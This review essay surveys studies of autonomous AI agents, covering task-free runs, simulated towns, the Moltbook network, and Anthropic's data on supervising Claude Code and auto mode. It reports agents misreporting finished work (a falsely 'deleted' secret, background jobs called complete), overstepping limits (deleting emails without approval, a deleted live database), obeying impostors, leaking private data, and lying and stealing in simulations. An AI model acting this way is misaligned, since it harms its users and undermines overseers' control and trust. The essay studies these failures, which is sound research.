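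Asking the models about their experience would not settle the question either. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) had six models read the records of task-free agents and rate the agents' experience on a ten-point scale, from none to a mental life as rich as a human's. The same record could score from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own records a 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs an average of 8.3.

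### Ten cycles with nothing but notes

Those ratings were a side experiment. Szeider mainly studied what agents do without a task when they have almost nothing to act on. Szeider ran each of six models three times. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final message in one cycle became its starting point for the next. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. The system prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want," and described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration".

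Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | All runs of GPT-5 and o3, one of Grok 4 | o3 designed a search method based on ant trails and wrote code for it |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4, one each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong |
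| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | All runs of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | Opus compared its identity to jazz improvisation |

None of the agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after the session ended. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from the models' training text, and does not claim that the agents were conscious.

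Three models in Szeider's study did the same kind of thing in all three runs, whereas 13 copies of Opus 4.7 in the island study diverged. Szeider's categories partly explain the difference, because they are so broad that every agent on the island might fall into the first one. Three GPT-5 runs in that category also worked on different projects. Szeider set the models' randomness at or near zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, and ran them for only ten cycles, which left little time for small differences to grow.

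An agent's surroundings probably also affect what it does. An agent with only a notebook and somebody to write to can do little except think and write, and its own situation is an obvious subject. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs on philosophy, but a later Opus model with blocks to throw spent most of its time on them. The models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat Szeider's patterns as personalities that would reappear in any setting.

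### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes about twelve weeks of activity by six agents called sami, liv, nyx, uro, me and ne. They had access to the internet, unlike the agents on the sealed island. They talked to one another and to people on a Discord server, and they could also post on X, run websites and take payments. They had long-term memory and could rewrite the files that described who they were. A timer woke them at intervals.

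The agents had no assigned task, but they had a reason to find one because every call to a model used part of a budget, and an agent whose budget ran out would stop for good. The researchers created accounts, repaired faults and made changes that the agents asked for, but did not interfere with the agents' daily activities.

Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 Discord messages by timing to separate spontaneous activity from reactions. They counted a message as a reaction, either to a person or to another agent, if anyone else had posted in the preceding 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first, almost all the agents' messages were reactions. Spontaneous messages rose steeply from late April and eventually made up most of the total.

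The agents became more active after their instructions changed. OpenClaw, the scaffold OpenLife is built on, described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and encouraged it to stay silent when it had nothing to do. In late April, Masumori and colleagues deleted these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the conversation records that the agents read. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the increase came from the agents' own development and how much from this reframing. The simplest reading is that the agents became more active because they were no longer told to be passive.

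Another problem with the 15-minute rule is that its results depend on how busy the server is. Suppose an agent posts at random moments and ignores everyone else. If the others post a total of six messages an hour, also at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one arrived in the 15 minutes before any given message from the agent, so only 22% of the agent's messages count as spontaneous. If the others slow down to two messages an hour, the spontaneous share rises to 61%, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

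Messages are less likely to count as spontaneous when the server is busier. On 9 May the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day, and the agents began to post less. The share of spontaneous messages stayed high, but some of it may reflect the quieter server. The rise in late April is more convincing because the agents were becoming more active at the time.

Even a spontaneous message usually had a trigger, because the timer had to wake the agent first. The requests to continue in the island study and the cycles in Szeider's study also started the agents. All three studies therefore show what agents choose to do after a program starts them, but none shows an agent starting itself.

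### Measuring whether the agents became distinct

Masumori and colleagues also asked whether the six agents were turning into distinct individuals. They converted each piece of an agent's writing into a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then calculated a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups separate:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

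For each text, a is its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and b is its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5, or 0.2. A score near 1 means an agent's writing is easy to tell apart from everyone else's, and a score near zero means the agents' texts overlap.

The average score for text that the agents produced without an incoming message was close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. The score for Discord conversations stayed near zero throughout, meaning the agents remained hard to tell apart when they talked to one another. The researchers used samples of equal size for each period, so the drop in activity after 9 May can't explain the result.

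As Masumori and colleagues point out, the score measures what the agents wrote about, so it doesn't establish that the agents had stable personalities. By June, uro had composed more than a thousand pieces of music and liv was making animations out of text characters. Agents with such different activities will score as distinct even if they would behave identically in a new situation.

The agents also ran on different models. Sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro, me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used a smaller model, Gemma 4. This alone can't explain why the score rose, unless removing the assistant instructions let existing differences between the models show. Comparing sami only with uro, and liv only with ne, would be a better test. The island study is stronger evidence that identical agents grow apart, because its 13 agents started out the same.

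### Activity that paid for itself once

OpenLife's agents began with a fixed balance of $600. They were busy, but none earned enough to keep running, so the researchers introduced the $15 daily allowance. The agents' only income by mid-June was $5, about eight hours' worth of the allowance, from a stranger who bought a book of essays by sami.

The agents were held back partly by websites that required phone numbers and proof of being human, and by how few people paid attention to their posts. They also made risky mistakes. For example, one agent, Liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. Afterwards, the agents began recording how much they trusted each of their contacts.

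Masumori and colleagues attribute the rest to the agents themselves. They found that a model that can competently solve a problem it is given is much worse at working out which problems it needs to solve to keep itself running. They suggest having one part of the system set concrete tasks and another carry them out.

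## Agent populations in a simulated world and on Moltbook

Emergence AI, a New York startup, ran an experiment in which agents had to keep paying to survive, as in OpenLife, but could also pass laws, rob one another and set fire to buildings. Fortune (2026) reported that the Claude agents built a largely stable democracy with no crime, while the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days.

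### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that were meant to run for 15 days. Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on a single model, a different one in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models. The agents had more than 40 places to visit, over 120 tools, lasting memories, and live news and weather from New York.

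Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. It could also steal up to ten credits at a time from another agent, although the rules banned theft, violence and arson. Any agent could propose a new law or another agent's removal, and a proposal needed 70% of the vote to pass.

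The crime counts in this table come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary of the experiment.

| Model | Survivors | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 12 new articles in the constitution |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 | 15 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None after about 4 days | 183 | A few proposals |
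| GPT-5-mini | None after 7 days | 2 | No votes |

Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town rather than 352, so the totals depend on what counts as a crime. They also depend on how long a town lasted. Grok's agents and Gemini's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's total is higher because its agents stayed alive.

Claude's agents were peaceful but not always honest. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent begged for credits while it still had some. That was the most in any town, but a lie told to five agents counted as five cases. The Grok town had four cases in about four days, a similar daily rate.

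### Crime did not keep the agents alive

Theft was the only crime that could pay for a recharge, and it made up 24 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town. Most of the rest were violence and arson, which brought the attacker no credits. This doesn't fit the title of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), which suggests that the agents broke the law because they had to.

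Crime doesn't seem to have killed many agents either. They could die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote on their removal. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied the published logs and concluded that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy. Some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging. Crime may still have contributed, since theft can leave an agent unable to recharge and a fire closes a building for four hours. But all the agents in the GPT-5-mini town died with almost no crime, and the Gemini town had the most crime and no deaths.

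The "self-destruction" refers mainly to one case, in which an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

### What the prompts invited

The agents' instructions banned crime but also suggested criminal acts. The prompt told every agent to maintain its "influence" and listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, then warned that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues say they included such tools to create moral dilemmas.

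Some roles went further. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to "take what you can". Breaking the law carried no official penalty. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that reports had no effect.

Given these prompts, it is unsurprising that some agents committed crimes. But the prompts can't explain why the towns differed, because Claude's agents had the same roles and tools and committed no crimes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models differ in how they respond when invited to break rules than that they break rules uninvited.

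In the Grok town, an agent threw the first punch within hours, and five of the ten agents had broken the law by the end of the first day. That doesn't fit the researchers' explanation, reported by Live Science, that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. A one-day test would have revealed the Grok agents' lawbreaking. The two-week run was more informative about Gemini's agents, whose crimes became more frequent over that time.

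### Whether the results repeat

Emergence AI says it ran each town several times and got the same broad outcome each time, though the numbers varied. It published figures for only one run of each town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues contradict the company's account, saying there was only one run per model. Either way, outsiders can't see how much the results varied.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town, with the original roles and a newer Grok model. They wanted a violent town in which to test their system for blocking crimes, and they adjusted the rules until they got one, so it was not an independent replication. But they ran it repeatedly, and in their first study, three runs without enforcement had 33, 4 and 0 crimes. Seven agents survived the run with 33 crimes, while only two or three survived each of the others, which is more evidence that crime and extinction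 are separate problems.

They later added a reward for crime. Five runs with identical rules then produced 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. Because runs vary this much, one run per model isn't enough to tell whether Grok or Gemini is more prone to crime. The gap between Claude's zero crimes and Gemini's 683 is much harder to explain by chance, particularly if the unpublished runs had similar results.

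A single agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the 917 crimes in the second study's rebuilt town. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as further conflict rather than a penalty. The role does not have this effect on every model. In Emergence AI's mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed three crimes, while two other Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216.

### Whether agents learn crime from one another

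Emergence AI's most important claim is that a safe agent can learn bad behaviour from the agents around it. Its evidence is that Claude agents committed crimes in the town they shared with agents running other models, but not in the town where every agent ran Claude.

One agent, Kade, committed all three such crimes. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent in the town committed none. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of the group around it. It looks more like retaliation, because Kade acted only against the agent that had attacked it. The behaviour still matters for safety, because a test in which nobody provokes Claude would not have revealed it.

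They also found that Grok agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, and suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. But Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed town, not including Anchor. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be fairer, and the published logs should make that possible.

In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Deepak Akkil says that after an agent receives a hug, it tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. The agents could be imitating each other, or they could all be responding to the same party or quarrel. The researchers could find out by having one agent hug others at random times.

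### From the simulation to real deployments

Emergence AI says its findings are not causal claims about the models. Akkil and colleagues add that they used cheap, fast versions, not each company's best. Emergence AI still concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain such agents and that future systems need formally verified safety controls. Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, goes further, suggesting that commercial models might be prone to ignoring other limits, such as those on pornography.

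The evidence for that is thin, because a model can treat an imaginary town as a game. Hyland-Wood and colleagues regard the crimes in their version as moves in a game and say their results reveal little about harm in the real world. They conclude more narrowly that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, which others who deal with the agent don't control. This also applies to real businesses. Prasenjit Dey, who heads Emergence AI in India, told Shaastra that companies will often run agents from several developers side by side, some less well tested than others.

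### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network launched in early 2026, is much larger and less controlled than the simulated world. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people can read along. One early dataset has about 44,000 posts from five days in January.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether the agents influence one another. The overall mix of topics on Moltbook soon settled, but individual agents remained very different. Each agent's topics changed only modestly over time. Votes did not lead agents to write more of what had been popular, and agents that talked to each other did not become more alike. Some agents became influential, but none stayed so, and the community never developed shared points of reference.

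*The Moltbook Files* (2026), which compares datasets and earlier findings, cites contrary findings on votes, in which agents shifted towards upvoted content and also drifted away from their assigned roles. It also cites reports of toxic posts concentrated in political and economic discussions, and of groups of agents coordinating to steal access keys.

These findings are hard to interpret because outsiders can't tell how much people contributed. According to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post in the name of a registered agent. An analysis of the site's first three days called the authorship of its content "fundamentally ambiguous". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, investigated several viral screenshots behind headlines about conscious AI. He traced some to people's marketing accounts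 and found that others showed posts that had never been on the site.

### Why a little human input can mislead

People can steer an agent without writing its posts. An owner can give it a rebellious personality, suggest a topic, or ask for more posts like its last popular one. To the public, posts made after that last request look the same as posts by an agent that is learning from votes. Owners who push their agents in different directions could also hide a real tendency among the agents to converge.

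Posts written by people most weaken claims about remarkable posts. Suppose that people write only 200 of 10,000 posts, or 2%. If a quarter of their posts are startling, compared with one in a thousand of the agents' posts, people will have written 50 startling posts and agents about ten. People would then have written about five out of six of the posts that journalists are likely to notice. A study of average behaviour might still be sound, but a claim that agents spontaneously founded a religion or turned against humanity would be unreliable.

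Removing posts that people wrote directly would help, but it would leave the posts they prompted agents to write. Researchers need to know what instructions an agent had before they can call its behaviour spontaneous. Emergence AI published its prompts and logs, so anyone can see that Anchor had instructions to cause conflict. When an agent starts a fight on Moltbook, readers can't check whether its owner told it to.

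### What counts as a society

News reports often describe both groups as societies. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for calling a group of agents a society and argue that no existing group meets them all. They assess Moltbook but don't discuss Emergence World. This table applies their definitions to both groups.

| Requirement | Emergence World | Moltbook |
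|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives: each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the group's | Met, since the roles have separate and sometimes conflicting goals | Unclear, because the owners' prompts are not public |
| Rules and governance: shared rules, with ways to settle disputes and consequences for violations | Partly met, since agents pass laws but crimes have no set penalty | Partly met, since the site determines how agents post, comment and vote |
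| Autonomy: the agents make most of the decisions themselves | Met, though the prompts push them towards action | Unclear, because people may be directing them |
| Scale and complexity: a large population whose lasting interactions produce patterns that no individual explains | Not met, with ten agents per town | Met, according to Lee and colleagues |

Lee and colleagues don't say how many agents are enough, but they consider an earlier simulation with 25 too small, so ten is also too few. A large population isn't enough by itself. They rule out chatbots that serve billions of people, because those chatbots form no lasting relationships with one another.

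That casts doubt on their favourable verdict on Moltbook's scale and complexity. The site has many agents, but Li, Li and Zhou found little sign that they change one another or build lasting influence. The evidence so far suggests that the ten agents in a simulated town behaved more like a society, since they formed alliances, held grudges and rewrote their constitution.

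## How much supervision agents get in everyday use

Researchers running a staged test decide in advance how closely to supervise an agent, while people using agents for their own work can change their minds partway through a job. Anthropic has published several studies of how these users decide, based mainly on Claude Code, its coding agent.

### How long agents work before stopping

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session and see when the user steps in. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Anthropic could examine each of these calls but couldn't link them into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept staff from reading it.

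The study measures how long turns last. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. If these long turns were spread evenly across users, someone who gave Claude 40 instructions a day would see one about every five working weeks.

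The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have become more trusting or more ambitious. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users gave Claude smaller tasks.

A faster model finishes the same job in less time, so it also helps to count the actions an agent takes per instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of about ten across about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Typical novices got about five actions per instruction, and experts in the task got about 12. Users made around 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

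The 70% may overstate how much control users have. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts accepted that option 86% of the time. A usage record could easily show such a choice as the analyst's.

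### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of the autonomy study, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

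The rise in interruptions per turn may not mean closer supervision, because a turn with more actions offers more chances to interrupt. Suppose new users get five actions per turn and experienced users get 12, as novices and experts did in the later study. New users would then interrupt once every 100 actions and experienced users once every 133. This comparison is rough, since a frequent user of Claude Code can still be a novice at a particular task.

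The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to correct it or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of online discussions, watches an agent to make sure it "doesn't make up criteria or change criteria as it goes."

Claude also stops to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval before acting. The counts don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. They would also leave out cases where an agent should have asked but didn't, as with the iPhone app, where the agent made up a telephone number.

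### How well people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. It then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated reviewer that checks each action before it happens.

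| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

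The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer might be more careful with real data. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, so how often auto mode blocks harmless commands also matters. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

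Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. The earlier approval figures therefore describe a default that most of these users no longer have. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

People also struggle to check an agent's work afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant who ordered food believed the agent's log, which listed three items, although the cart contained two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.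 Each study had only 12 participants, so a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

Checking the finished product isn't enough because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, an agent can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that long-term use of automated systems weakens the skills an overseer needs.

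People might supervise agents better if agents consulted them on fewer but bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposed system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones. But a plan can't reveal every dangerous command, so agents would still need automated checks on their individual actions.

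### Which tasks carry risk

Claude scored the sampled tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell which trades were real. It suspects that many of the riskiest actions, such as apparent thefts of data, were security tests.

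About 73% of the tool calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. This figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one job. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that chance, but the share of jobs with an irreversible action could still be far higher than 0.8%.

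None of these records include what happened afterwards. In its later study, Anthropic looked for signs of success within the session, such as passing tests or a satisfied user. It found them in 15% of novices' sessions and about 30% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge, but it couldn't see whether anybody later used the code. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real coding sessions partly because nobody had good evidence on how much of an agent's output developers keep.

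### Whether agents could handle more freedom

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours with its own finding that the longest one in a thousand turns lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns against comparing these numbers directly, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. This difference could account for the whole gap. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Most turns are far shorter, possibly because most instructions are for small jobs.

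Users also have a good reason to limit agents' autonomy, because someone whose live database is at risk will want a much higher success rate than the 50% used for METR's figure.

Anthropic also has evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less supervision evidently didn't prevent better results. But the models also improved over those months, so the staff may have given Claude more freedom as it became able to work with less help.

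*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a later study of Anthropic's workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour their users worked. Even so, interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. This is good evidence that human attention limits how much work agents do, but weaker evidence that the agents could have managed without a reply, because they may have asked some questions that only the user could answer.

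The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument about unused ability. All three companies sell agents and would benefit if customers gave them more to do. The argument may still be right, but a trial that randomly assigned users to different levels of supervision would be more convincing than any of these comparisons.

### Tools that read and tools that act

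An agent's freedom also depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 agent tools that developers had published by February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to other software. Claude sorted them by what they let an agent do, and people who checked samples agreed with 81% of its choices.

| Type of tool | What it lets an agent do | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
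|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read or look up information | Search the internet | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Analyse information | Work through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Change something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% by February 2026. Much of the increase came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein argues that these are harder to govern than single-purpose tools. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, but an agent with a browser might download either a file it needs or a virus.

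Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as looking after computer systems. Finance is the main exception. MCP servers are packages of related tools, and the number that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. If a browser package has 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, each download adds 15 to the action count and five to the perception count, even if the agent only reads pages. The figures are therefore better evidence of what developers want agents to be able to do than of what agents do.

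The count also doesn't measure supervision, since an agent may need approval each time it uses a powerful tool. Data from other companies don't measure it either, because they mostly cover the subjects agents work on and the countries their users live in. Stein does cite a survey of practitioners in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

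### Two weeks with six assistants

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with powerful tools and few restrictions. They set up six assistants in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the iPhone app experiment. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account, files and a lasting memory, and could rewrite its own instructions. Each also had an owner, the person who had set it up. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, and many tried to make them misbehave.

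The agents often took orders from people who were not their owners, running commands and moving files for almost anyone if the request didn't look harmful, even when it did nothing for the owner. One agent, Ash, turned away someone posing as its owner, but accepted the same impostor in a new conversation and deleted its own memory files. After another researcher complained about a real breach of privacy, Ash gave in to one demand after another and agreed to leave the Discord server, staying only because its owner told it to.

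The agents were also unreliable with private information. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but later disclosed an email that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

Some of the agents' reports were false. One agent, Ash, agreed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. It reset its email program instead, which cut off its own access, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still read the email in the online mailbox. Another time, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished replying but kept replying.

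Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days after a researcher asked them to respond to each other. This used only about 60,000 tokens, one hundred-thousandth of what the Fermat project needed. More seriously, agents started background programs with no stopping point and then reported the job complete.

The agents sometimes behaved well under pressure. One refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents and turned down more than 14 versions of a request for restricted technical information. Others refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored messages. One agent noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to a second agent. It warned the second agent, which had already complied, and the two agreed to be more careful.

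In another case, two agents rejected a stranger's claim that someone had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the owner through one of those accounts, so the check would not have detected a real takeover.

Shapira and colleagues see the opposite of a deployment overhang. They argue that the agents took steps that require a high level of autonomy, such as changing their own configuration, but couldn't reliably recognise when a job was beyond them and hand it back. The agents also rarely started anything themselves, even when told to act autonomously, though faulty timers may have contributed.

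Both views could be right about different work. A coding agent usually serves one person, who can test its changes and often undo them. These assistants dealt with twenty people who wanted different things. Like the shopkeeper in the newsroom, they had no reliable way to tell who was entitled to give them orders.

### How often agents overstep

Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that such failures are possible. They were looking for weaknesses, several of them had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and they didn't record every failed attempt. Their study therefore can't show how often the attacks succeeded, let alone how often an ordinary user would run into the same problems.

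Researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities have since found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That rate depends on the situations the researchers chose, and ordinary jobs may give an agent fewer chances to overstep.

According to the same article, this also happened outside tests. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for her approval. The agent started deleting them, and she had to run to another computer to stop it. Only an instruction to the model required her approval. A scaffold that blocked deletions until she clicked a button would have worked even if the model had lost track of that instruction.

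*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified 12 kinds of failure in 695 publicly reported incidents. All 12 occurred both when a person was involved at every step and when the agent took the lead. This suggests that closer supervision won't eliminate any of them, though they may not have been equally common in both settings. The settings did differ in how much the user could do about a failure. For example, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database in 2025, the founder found out only afterwards.

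Public incident reports leave out failures that nobody publicised and all the jobs that went well. To calculate how often agents cause harm in everyday use, researchers would need to know how many jobs people gave them and how many ended in harm. Anthropic has some of this information for Claude Code. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates for all sessions are presumably much lower, since the system flags sessions that look suspicious. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work, so auto mode may not be the reason for the lower rate.

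## How behaviour changes during long runs and between model generations

An agent can lose track of an instruction partway through a job, as Summer Yue's email agent may have done, even though its model stays the same. An agent's behaviour can also change because it has rewritten its own notes or because its owner has switched it to a newer model. These changes have different causes, and researchers have to measure them differently.

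| Change | What stays the same | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: the history of messages and actions grows during a run | Model, scaffold, tools and starting notes | Compare early and late behaviour, and add runs without the long history or the outside pressure |
| Self-modification: the agent rewrites its notes, tools or instructions | Model | Save copies of the agent at intervals and test each on old and new tasks, beside a copy that never updates |
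| Replacement: a new model takes over | Scaffold, tools and tasks | Run both models at the same time in the same conditions |

A shopkeeper agent that runs for a year will build up a long history, revise its notes and probably get a new model, so all three can happen in one project.

### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent read news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy clients and staff, all of which favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

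The drift score is the share of its available money that an agent put into the right stocks without this pressure, minus the share it put in with the pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. With the emissions goal, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

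A high drift score may reflect acceptable adaptation rather than failure. A human fund manager might also change strategy if clients kept asking for greener investments. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation as an open problem.

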